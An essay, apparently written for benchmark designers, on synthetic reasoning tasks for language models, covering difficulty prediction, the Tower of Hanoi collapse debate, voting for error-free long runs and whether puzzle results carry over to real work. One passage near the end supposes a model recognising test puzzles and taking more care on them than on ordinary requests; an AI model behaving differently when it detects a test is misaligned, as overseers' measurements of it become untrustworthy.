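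Such ratings could be used to check a planted task's difficulty parameters. If a designer raises the number of steps and the ratings for reasoning rise while those for background knowledge don't change, the parameter probably works as intended. But the ratings describe a finished item, so the designer still has to find the settings that produce the desired ratings.

Krsteski and Meyer's results give reason for caution about predicting task difficulty on new benchmarks. They collected results for 497 AI agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, web browsing and mathematics, and used Rasch's model to estimate each task's difficulty relative to others in its benchmark. They then tried to predict that difficulty from the task's description alone, using features that included the text's length, its structure, and how uncertain several small language models were while reading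 another model's reasoning about the task. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 when it did not. The lower correlation means the predictor would put two random tasks from a benchmark in the right order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Text length alone gave a correlation of only about 0.1.

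They also show that AUC, a common measure of predictive accuracy, can make a poor predictor look good. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still reached 0.715, because it accounted for which agents were strong. One that gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark reached 0.806, although it couldn't rank tasks within a benchmark.

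Al-Haque and Johnson report an AUC of 0.863 for predicting whether a coding agent would fix a software problem. They studied only one agent, so differences in ability between agents can't inflate the figure. But they split 45,769 tasks at random into training and test sets, and with about 29 tasks per software project, most test tasks came from projects that were also in the training set. The result is strong evidence that difficulty is predictable within a collection, but only weak evidence that it is predictable in a new one.

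Their most useful features were the size of the project and properties of the known solution, especially how many separate places in the code it changes. The designer of a planted task always has the solution in advance, which people who assign real work rarely do. Waugh's best predictor of failure on pencil puzzles, how far a program could compress the list of moves, also came from the solution.

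A wrong difficulty prediction can reveal a problem with a task. If agents find a task much harder than its features suggest, the task may be broken, and if much easier, they may have seen it before. Krsteski and Meyer looked at two coding tasks that OpenAI had audited. The one that lacked necessary information was harder than predicted, and the one that models had probably seen in training was easier. Two examples are too few to show how often this works, but on a generator with well-measured weights it would be an easy way to choose which items to inspect by hand.

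### Results on newer models

The strongest models in the controlled experiments, from late 2025, were those tested on REL. Their results, and Utsho and colleagues' puzzle results for GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, support the broad finding that accuracy falls as a task requires more dependent steps or considering more things together. The difficulty levels at which accuracy collapses are less likely to hold for later models. Reasoning models already handled much longer lookaheads than GPT-4o did, and a model that can run code can find a path through any of these networks with a short program.

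It is less clear whether more reasoning would help models on tasks with high relational complexity. The REL study raised the token limit from 4,096 to 16,384 and found gains of 2 to 3 points on the grid tasks. But 16,384 tokens is still low for a reasoning model, as Nemotron's attempts at the random formulas show, so a higher limit might produce larger gains.

The sizes of the red-herring and relabelling effects were each measured on one model, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 respectively, and may be quite different for current models. GPT-5, a stronger model, was at least sensitive to the form of a problem when Zhang and colleagues rewrote their formulas as problems about networks. Because the weights of the difficulty parameters can change between models, a designer should estimate them again for each new model, using a few hundred instances spread over the settings and another few hundred held back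 to test the predictions.

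## Interpreting a collapse in accuracy: Tower of Hanoi and river crossing

Accuracy often falls to zero when a difficulty parameter is raised far enough, and the reason can be hard to identify. In the best-known case, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles passed a certain size. Some readers took this as proof that the models do not really reason, while critics blamed the test. The critics were right about some of the river crossing puzzles, but their main objection to the Tower of Hanoi test does not hold up.

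### The four puzzles

In Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Checker Jumping has N red and N blue checkers in a row with one gap, and the two colours must change places by sliding or jumping forward. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

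| Puzzle | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ᴺ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to N | By 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3, o3-mini at two settings, and a smaller model derived from R1. They ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models could not run code. A simulator replayed each list of moves, and any wrong move made the attempt a failure.

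Reasoning models did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles but not on small ones, and both kinds failed on large ones. Near the puzzle size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although most attempts were well below the token limit.

Giving the models an algorithm did not help them on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because following a procedure should take less work than inventing one. But the Checker Jumping algorithm is a search that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the models still had to find the solution. The Hanoi algorithm is the standard recursive procedure. It probably didn't help because the models already knew it, which suggests they had trouble carrying it out.

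### How small errors add up

To move N disks, a player moves the top N − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2ᴺ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move wrong with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, it solves the puzzle with probability 0.999 raised to the number of moves.

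| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 6 in a quadrillion |

The curve falls from 77% to below 2% over four disks, although the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. It looks steep partly because the horizontal axis shows disks instead of moves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the number of steps that a model completes with probability s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy on each step. The model has an even chance of completing 693 steps at an error rate of 0.1%, but only 69 at 1%. For Hanoi, this tenfold difference in error rate shifts the curve by just over three disks.

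### Was the error rate constant?

Adding a disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move stays the same, it roughly squares the chance of success. An examiner can check results against this prediction to test whether a model's error rate changes with the number of disks. DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks. Squaring that gives a predicted success rate of 3.3% for nine disks, at which 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time. R1's collapse at nine disks is therefore consistent with a constant error rate.

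Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are harder to explain with a constant error rate per move. With extended reasoning, it solved nearly all puzzles with five disks. If its accuracy there was 95%, a constant error rate would give about 66% at eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at that size. The positions of its first errors also suggest that the error rate changed. It got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. When almost every attempt fails, a constant error rate would put the first error at about the same move in both cases.

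Sinha and colleagues studied how error rates change during a long task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in the experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake when it answered without reasoning first.

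The researchers then inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, except for models that reason before answering. Even with a completely correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the record's length also did some harm. In Tower of Hanoi, length is a more likely cause of failure than earlier mistakes, because a puzzle counts as failed at the first wrong move and the list has no mistakes before that move. A reasoning model may still have made mistakes in its notes before it wrote the list.

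Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by running R1 at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most likely next token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out sampling noise as the main cause but not compounding errors, since the most likely token can also be wrong.

### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply to the Apple study is Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen had the idea, ran the experiments and noticed the main mistake in the study's River Crossing test, while Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, did most of the writing. Lawsen wrote in a note on contributions that Claude deserved to be first author but that the preprint site's rules did not allow it.

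Lawsen's first objection was that long solutions did not fit within the token limit. An early version assumed that models wrote out the complete list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which would leave room for only six or seven disks, close to where accuracy fell. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers pointed out that models wrote the list only once on large puzzles. At ten tokens per move, eight disks take about 2,550 tokens and twelve take about 41,000, both within the limit of 64,000.

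The revised paper argues instead that models choose to stop early. It cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures on the largest puzzles, and perhaps why the models wrote less. But it would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. They have since removed puzzles with more than twelve disks.

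Two later studies tested the objection by asking for fewer moves at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves, then continue from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. Most of their moves were legal, but they went back and forth without reaching the goal.

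*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a Tower of Hanoi tool that made one move at a time, blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Both models' accuracy collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often repeated the same loops. These were single runs of models without extended reasoning, so the exact number of disks at which accuracy collapsed is uncertain. But the models did not need to write long answers or keep track of the disks, so the likely problem was choosing the next move.

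### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen correctly objected that some of the original study's River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people have no solution, so even a perfect solver would have scored zero on them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues show that a two-seat boat can carry at most three pairs across and a three-seat boat at most five, while a boat with four or more seats can carry any number. Lawsen also says that the study marked models down for recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but cites no response in which a model recognised this.

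Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles, calling them less suitable for testing planning but not saying that they have no solution. They reply that most models had already failed at three pairs, where 11 moves are enough, and that the first error came as early as move 4. Small errors adding up cannot explain this, because a model would have to get about 24% of its moves wrong to fail 95% of the time over 11 moves. Models may also fail because they misapply the rules. In one published extract from its reasoning on a puzzle with just two pairs, Claude rejected a safe first crossing because it misapplied the rule about agents.

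The replication shows that not all reasoning models share the early failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs and a two-seat boat, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Partners are never separated, so no crossing can break the rule. With five pairs and three seats, this method doesn't work and there are few valid solutions. The number of pairs is therefore a poor difficulty parameter unless the designer also reports the size of the boat.

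### A million moves without an error

If small errors compound, correcting them at every move should make much longer solutions possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and made a separate series of calls for each move:

1. Give the model a written strategy, the current position and the previous move, and ask for the next move and the resulting position.
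2. Discard any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. Keep asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. The mathematics of voting explains how this is possible. If an answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability

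1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and an answer is accepted once it leads by three votes, a wrong answer is accepted about once in a billion moves. The chance of completing all million moves is then 99.9%. Without voting, the same error rate leaves almost no chance of solving even a 15-disk puzzle.

Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. In the Apple study, Claude's error rate seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle. That rise may therefore come more from producing a long solution in one response than from the extra disks. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differed.

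The result provides little evidence about planning, because people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. That may be why this system succeeded where models failed in the move-by-move tests by Su and by Dellibarda Varela, although the system also left out most of the history and used voting. No experiment has separated the effects of all these differences.

### When the errors fall on the same few steps

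Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one at every step. In the million-move run, errors were somewhat correlated. More steps had two wrong answers in a row than would be expected by chance, especially before the researchers discarded long and badly formatted answers. One step took 18 rounds to settle.

The problem is much worse in Checker Jumping. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models an explicit strategy and asked for one move at a time. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was no more than 8% at any step. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors at most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it was wrong more than half the time at a few steps. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 of each colour. When they made errors, the models had usually chosen the right move but copied the board incorrectly, for example by leaving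 out one checker from a long row of the same colour.

Suppose a model attempts a puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves. It is always right on 194 of them and right 40% of the time on the remaining one. Its average accuracy per move is 99.7%, but it solves the puzzle only 40% of the time. Voting on each move until one answer leads by three votes lowers this to 23%, because the wrong answer usually wins at the difficult step. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over all 195 moves, the model would solve the puzzle 55% of the time without voting and almost always with it.

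The actual results also depended heavily on a few steps. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. A constant error rate could not produce this pattern, and a designer who stopped testing at 15 would have reported a collapse.

To handle the difficult steps, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions whenever the votes disagreed, then combined the predictions. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate to 100% at 15 and 80% at 17, but each solution to the largest puzzle used about 43 million tokens.

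### With and without code

A model can avoid executing a long sequence of moves by writing a program to do it. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though with too few trials for a precise estimate. The models could evidently produce a correct algorithm, but it appears in many textbooks, so this is weak evidence that they could work out a solution to an unfamiliar puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues exclude code for a similar reason, comparing it to using software in an exam on integration by hand.

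Newer models can execute much longer tasks without code. On Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, R1 could complete just over 100 steps in a single response, while Claude 4 Sonnet could complete 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. GPT-5.2, the newest model in any of these experiments, ran at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The sizes at which the 2025 models failed may therefore not be the limits of current models.

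### Finding the cause of a collapse

A designer who sees accuracy fall to zero can run the following checks, starting with the cheapest:

| Possible cause | What to run | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken items | An independent solver on every instance | No solution exists, or the verifier rejects a correct one |
| Output limit | The same items with a higher token limit | Cut-off answers become complete |
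| Refusal or stopping early | A request to continue from the last position | The moves so far were correct, and the model can finish |
| Execution slips | Single moves from correct positions, with the strategy supplied | Errors persist although the model knows the method |
| Planning failure | The same single moves without the strategy | Accuracy is much lower than with the strategy |

The designer should record the first wrong move in every failed attempt, since the final answer can be misleading. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk puzzle, then placed disk 5 on top of disk 3. It kept generating moves, and its output ended at move 63 with a statement that the puzzle was solved, although solving seven disks takes at least 127 moves.

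When testing single moves, the designer should ask for the move and the new position separately, as Pushkin and Abbé did. They found that o4-mini's errors on Checker Jumping came mainly from updating the board incorrectly, while its errors on Tower of Hanoi came mainly from choosing the wrong move. The designer should also sample each step many times, because an average over all steps can hide a step that nearly always fails. The designer can start the planning runs from unusual legal positions to reduce the influence of memorised solutions.

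Multiplying the success rates of the individual moves predicts how often the model will complete the whole puzzle. Suppose a model gets 99.8% of single moves right with eight disks, and no move is especially difficult. The shortest solution takes 255 moves, so the model should solve about 60% of the puzzles. If it solves only 10% when it writes the full solution at once, isolated slips cannot account for the difference. The designer can then show the model the first 200 correct moves and ask for the next one. If the model makes more errors this way than when it sees only the current position, the long record is part of the problem.

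## Does hardness in synthetic tasks resemble hardness in real work?

A model's failure on Tower of Hanoi may be weak evidence of how it would handle real work, even when the cause of the failure is known. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A 3-SAT test of search lacks it if the model can pass the formula to a SAT solver. Ecological validity is the degree to which results carry over to real work, and a test can have construct validity without it. For example, a model may solve scheduling puzzles by sound reasoning and still draw up a poor rota for a hospital ward because the manager forgot to mention that two of the nurses share a car.

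### The argument from puzzles to real work

Suppose a hospital wants to use scheduling puzzles to choose a model for its rotas. The case for doing so has three premises, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Models that do better on the puzzles also do better on real rotas. To test this, the hospital runs the same models on both and compares the rankings.
2. The same things make both tasks hard. If extra constraints cause most failures on the puzzles, they should also cause most failures on the rotas.
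3. A model that gets better at the puzzles gets better at rotas. The test is to train a model on puzzles and then give it rotas, which it has not practised.

Similar model rankings on synthetic tasks and real work are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. Newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a spelling test and a scheduling test might rank them similarly. Training models on synthetic tasks and then testing them on real work is a real experiment, but a gain may come from something incidental, such as learning the required answer format. The evidence needed depends on the claim. A hospital that only wants to pick a model can rely on the rankings, but a researcher who concludes from puzzles that models cannot plan also needs to show that they fail at real work for the same reasons.

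### Random and industrial formulas

Engineers use SAT solvers for hardware and software verification, planning and scheduling, and the resulting formulas behave very differently from random ones. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) reports that modern solvers handle many very large industrial formulas efficiently but cannot solve most random formulas that are much smaller. Solvers also specialise in one kind or the other, and the SAT competitions rank them on separate tracks. On almost all industrial formulas, whether from hardware verification, planning or cryptography, the best solvers are those that learn a new clause from each conflict. A ranking on random formulas is therefore a poor guide to which solver an engineer should use.

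Part of the explanation is that industrial formulas come in blocks. A circuit, for example, has components whose inner parts interact mostly with each other. To measure this, Ansótegui and colleagues draw a network in which each variable is a point and a link joins two variables that share a clause. Each clause contributes a total weight of 1, so a clause with three variables adds 1/3 to each of its three links. They then divide the points into groups, called communities, and compute the modularity

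Q = Σ (Wᵢ − Dᵢ²),

where Wᵢ is the share of all link weight that lies inside community i, and Dᵢ is the community's share of all link ends. The second term is the share that would fall inside the community if the same links joined points at random. If a formula has ten equal communities and 90% of the weight lies inside them, Q is 0.9 − 10 × 0.1², or 0.8. If the links ignored the communities, only 10% would lie inside and Q would be zero.

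Most of the industrial formulas in the study had high modularity, while random ones had very little. Earlier work had found that modularity correlates with the running time of clause-learning solvers. Learned clauses usually connect variables from different communities, so they gradually break up the formula's original structure.

Community structure is an incomplete explanation of why some formulas are easy to solve. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that satisfiability remains NP-hard even for formulas with good community structure, under a class of measures of that structure. Communities alone therefore cannot guarantee that a formula is easy, though typical formulas with communities may still be.

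Designers have built generators that produce random formulas with high modularity, partly because industrial formulas are few and take a lot of computation to solve. Such a generator copies one feature and may miss others. For instance, nearly every variable in a random formula near the phase transition appears about equally often, whereas in most industrial formulas a few variables appear very often and the rest rarely. Designers can test the imitations directly by checking whether solvers finish in the same order on them as on real industrial formulas.

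### Inserted and natural bugs

Software security has a similar problem. A fuzzer looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes. Natural bugs with known causes are scarce, so researchers often test fuzzers on bugs they inserted themselves.

LAVA, the best-known tool for inserting bugs into programs, works much like a generator of planted tasks. It runs a program on an ordinary input and finds parts of the input that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that crashes the program if one of those parts equals a chosen constant, and confirms that an input with that value triggers the crash.

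Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, asked whether using synthetic bugs is an ecologically valid way to compare fuzzers. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets for 733,000 CPU-hours. Some targets also contained natural bugs, 50 in all, already listed in a public catalogue of security flaws, and the fuzzers found none of them. In the tested versions of the SQLite database and the packet analyser tcpdump, the fuzzers found 83 of 132 inserted bugs and none of 46 natural ones.

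The inserted bugs differed from real ones mainly in location. LAVA can confirm a bug only in code that its test run reaches, so the inserted bugs lie near the path that ordinary inputs take through the program, where fuzzers also spend most of their time. Bugs placed further away would be more realistic, but the designer might not know whether any input could trigger them. A variant of LAVA inserted 97 bugs into a JPEG decoder, at the edge of the code that earlier runs had reached, without finding inputs that trigger them. The fuzzers found one, and the other 96 may be impossible to trigger. The method that guarantees the answer also restricts which problems the designer can make, as it does for integrals made by differentiation.

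Inserted bugs also allowed shortcuts. Many fuzzers can use a dictionary, a list of constants taken from the program, which may contain the value that triggers an inserted bug. In newer versions of LAVA, a bug is triggered only when three parts of the input satisfy an equation such as xy − z = C, where C is a constant. These bugs were harder to find, but Bundt and colleagues concluded that inserted bugs were still significantly easier to find than natural ones.

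The experiment shows that finding inserted bugs does not mean a fuzzer will find natural ones. It cannot show whether inserted bugs rank fuzzers correctly, because none of the eight fuzzers found any of the natural bugs. Inserted bugs did separate the fuzzers, which is an argument for using them. Fuzzers that combined random changes to the input with symbolic execution, which works out what input would reach a given line of code, did especially well. Natural bugs are also hard to use as a test because bug reports are often too vague to tell whether a fuzzer has rediscovered a particular bug, and a collection of known bugs favours techniques like those that found them.

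Programmers also insert artificial faults to see whether a project's own tests would catch a mistake. The fuzzing result does not settle whether that works, because the people who write such tests know which parts of the program to run, whereas a fuzzer has to find inputs that reach the fault.

### Do the same language models come out on top?

Models' scores on different puzzles often agree less than one might expect. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 14 open-weight models on four tests. CogniLoad tests whether a model can keep track of people whose clothes and tastes keep changing, GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, ProofWriter tests deduction from stated rules, and ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' accuracies on each pair of tests, with a 95% interval.

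| Pair of tests | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and ZebraLogic | 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.92 |
| CogniLoad and GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.04 to 0.93 |
| CogniLoad and ZebraLogic | 0.35 | −0.25 to 0.88 |
| CogniLoad and ProofWriter | 0.33 | −0.27 to 0.70 |
| GSM8K and ProofWriter | 0.30 | −0.36 to 0.71 |
| ProofWriter and ZebraLogic | 0.29 | −0.30 to 0.76 |

Four of the six intervals include zero, so for most pairs the data cannot rule out that the rankings are unrelated. ProofWriter and ZebraLogic have the lowest correlation, although both test deduction, while arithmetic and logic grids have the highest. Two tests of "reasoning" may therefore rank models differently. Ranking models by correct answers per 1,000 tokens usually gave more consistent results than ranking them by accuracy, with a median correlation of 0.64 against 0.34, but this measure also depends on how much a model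 tends to write.

Ratings from Henniger and Poesia's puzzle duels agree better with other benchmarks. Two models take turns writing a puzzle, and the writer scores if its own solution works and its opponent finds none. A tournament of 918 duels among 18 models cost about $2,400. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.72 with SWE-Bench Pro, 0.77 with both a graduate-level science test and a set of text adventures, and 0.84 with the ARC-AGI pattern puzzles. Ratings from three separate tournaments agreed with each other at 0.95, so chance in the duels explains little of the disagreement with the other tests.

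SWE-Bench Pro is the closest of these to real work, since it draws on actual software repositories. Its correlation of 0.72 with the duels comes largely from the gap between strong and weak models, such as GPT-4o, which is last on both. Among the top six models in the duels, the rank correlation with SWE-Bench Pro is about −0.3, based on the published scores. GPT-5.4 came first in the duels but fifth of the six on SWE-Bench Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came sixth in the duels and third on SWE-Bench Pro. Six models are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but the duels would have been almost no help in choosing a coding model from among the leaders.

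### Real and invented laws for the same problems

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* makes the most direct comparison between real and artificial tasks. Its benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, presents 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, each in two versions. In the real version, the model receives scientific data and proposes a formula. A formula that predicts new data as well as the best published one scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. In the invented version, the designers add new terms to a published formula, fit the extended formula to the same data and hide it in a simulator that the model can query. Recovering the published part earns 0.5, and recovering the whole law earns 1.

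Across 14 models, average scores on the version with invented laws and the version with real data had a correlation of 0.83, so the models ranked similarly on both. The correlation is the same without GPT-4o-mini, which came last on both, so it does not depend on one very weak model.

The invented versions did not show which real problems were hard. For GPT-6, the best model on both versions, the correlation between its scores on the real and invented versions of each problem was only 0.06. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. On the rise of atmospheric carbon dioxide, it beat the published formula on real data but recovered only the general trend of the invented law. On how crystals bend light of different colours, it did worse than the published formula on real data but recovered the invented law in full.

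Some of this mismatch comes from the scoring. One score measures prediction and the other measures the form of the law, and the real score also depends on how good the published formula already is. Each model attempted each version only once, so chance lowers the correlation further. Even so, a researcher could not use GPT-6's failures on the invented laws to predict which real datasets it would do poorly on.

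Familiarity with the published formula also had different effects in the two versions. When every model could reproduce the formula without seeing data, the models recovered the published part of the invented law 92% of the time, compared with 61% when no model knew the formula. They recovered the complete law 12% to 13% of the time, regardless of familiarity. On real data, they beat the published formula on 12% of the familiar problems and 36% of the unfamiliar ones. The models may have settled for formulas they knew, or the best-known formulas may be hard to improve on.

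### Equal scores with different causes

Two models can also get nearly the same score on a synthetic test for different reasons, and the difference would matter in real work. On CogniLoad, where Kaiser and colleagues limited the prompt and response together to 32,768 tokens, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%. o4-mini finished 98% of its answers and got 78% of those right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro finished only 77% but got 97% of those right. In a job without such a limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro might do much better than o4-mini, though the problems it left unfinished were probably harder than the rest.

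A common test of long documents hides a single sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. This measures whether the model can locate a fact, but a lawyer reading a contract with ten amendments must also apply each change in order. CogniLoad is closer to the lawyer's task, because some of its statements change the state of the person the question asks about and the rest are irrelevant. Increasing the number of statements from 20 to 250 lowered the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens by about 70% to 90% for most models, while the share of relevant statements had less effect.

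That drop is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because a model that stayed just as accurate but wrote 12.5 times as much for 12.5 times as many statements would show a drop of 92%. To find out whether the hidden-sentence test predicts performance on contracts, a designer would have to compare models' accuracy on both and check whether they lose track of the same kinds of change.

### Does practice on puzzles improve other work?

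If puzzles exercise an ability that real work needs, training on them should help with that work. Ning and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B on 22 of their hidden-rule path games. On private games with new rules, the model then solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67 before training. On four tests by other researchers, its average score rose by 4.1 points, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 6.2.

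| Outside test | What it measures | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Decoding invented ciphers | 4.8 |
| WILT | Share of possible rules that the first five experiments eliminate | 2.3 |
| PhysGym | Finding laws in simulated physics | 3.4 |
| Failing to Falsify | Share of tests that go against the model's own guess | 6.1 |

The gains on CipherBank and WILT are the best supported. The interval for PhysGym reaches down to zero, and the interval for Failing to Falsify includes zero. The Failing to Falsify measure is also a doubtful sign of progress, because a player that makes more negative tests does not always find more rules.

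Ning and colleagues describe this in their abstract as transfer to real-world tasks, which overstates the result. All four outside tests are constructed, and all involve inferring hidden rules, the skill that the training games exercised. The result is good evidence that the model learned something more general than how to draw paths on a grid, but not that it became better at real work. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not improve on the training games, so it could not be used to test transfer.

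Other studies report wider effects. Ning and colleagues cite one in which training on the video games Sokoban and Tetris improved a model's planning in a simulated online shop, and another in which a model gained up to 10 points on eight reasoning benchmarks after playing competitive games against itself. These studies, too, measured the benefit on benchmarks. Stojanovski and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit depends on the model as well as the puzzles.

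### What artificial tasks offer and what they leave out

The strongest reason to use synthetic tasks is that the designer can change one thing at a time. CogniLoad independently varies the number of statements, their complexity and the share that are relevant. Ning and colleagues could separate finding a rule from using it. Nobody can do this with a failed research project, where a bad result may come from the idea, the data or the person who ran it.

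Another advantage of an invented law is exact grading, since the designer can compare the answer with the law itself. On the real datasets in SciLaws-Bench, nobody knows the true law, so a judge has to decide whether a formula makes scientific sense. In one nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in how well they predicted, the better predictor was also the more scientifically valid one only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half.

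The same features make artificial tasks unlike most work. A scheduling puzzle states every constraint and has a solution, and a program can check the solver's answer. The ward manager may not learn that one nurse's availability was out of date until the rota fails. Two of her rules may conflict, and she has to decide which one to bend. She may also want the rota to be fair without being able to define fairness. A good worker notices such problems and asks about them, but the puzzle doesn't test this skill because it contains everything the solver needs.

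Designers can relax some of these conditions without giving up the known answer, as Bentham and Srikumar did with their unanswerable questions. An artificial ward could omit an availability form and include a simulated manager who supplies it when asked. The designer would still define success in advance, a definition the real manager doesn't have.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Inserted bugs sometimes have obviously machine-generated variable names, and Bundt and colleagues warn that such traces let developers tune their tools to the benchmark. A grid puzzle with numbered clues is just as easy to recognise. A model trained on thousands of them may check its answer carefully when it sees one, but take less care over a request in a hurried email. In that case, the score would accurately measure what the model can do on puzzles but be a poor guide to what it will do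 at work.

### Checking a synthetic test against a small real sample

A designer can find out how far a synthetic test carries over without replacing it. For the hospital, the check might run as follows:

1. State the claim in advance, for example that the puzzle scores will identify the best two of ten models for drawing up rotas.
2. Take about 50 past rota requests at random, including the messy ones. Choosing only clear requests would turn the real sample into another set of puzzles.
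3. Run all ten models on both sets with the same tools and token limits. Include several models of similar strength, since those are the ones the hospital must choose between.
4. Have ward managers grade the rotas without knowing which model made them. Two managers should grade some of the same rotas, to show how much they disagree.
5. Compare the rankings, and check whether the puzzles predict the results better than a general benchmark does. If they do not, the puzzles may be measuring only that some models are stronger overall.
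6. Record why each rota failed, and count the constraints in each request. If failures become more common as constraints increase in both sets, the difficulty parameter has some meaning outside the puzzles.
7. Change one thing that should matter, such as supplying a scheduling program, and see whether it helps on both sets.

Small samples limit what this can show. A model that succeeds on 60% of 50 requests has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so many of the ten models will be too close to rank. Having few models also makes the correlation uncertain. Even with 14 models, an observed rank correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.8. The failure records are therefore often more informative than the correlation. If 15 of 20 failed rotas went wrong because the model did not ask about missing information, the puzzles are testing the wrong thing, however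 closely the rankings agree.

Item response theory, the family of methods that includes Rasch's model, can make better use of a small sample. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate a language model's ability from 50 questions per benchmark. The estimates also carried over to harder tests of the same kind, for example from one year's AIME mathematics competition to the next year's. The method needs question difficulties calculated from earlier models' answers, and it worked poorly on benchmarks whose questions were similarly difficult.

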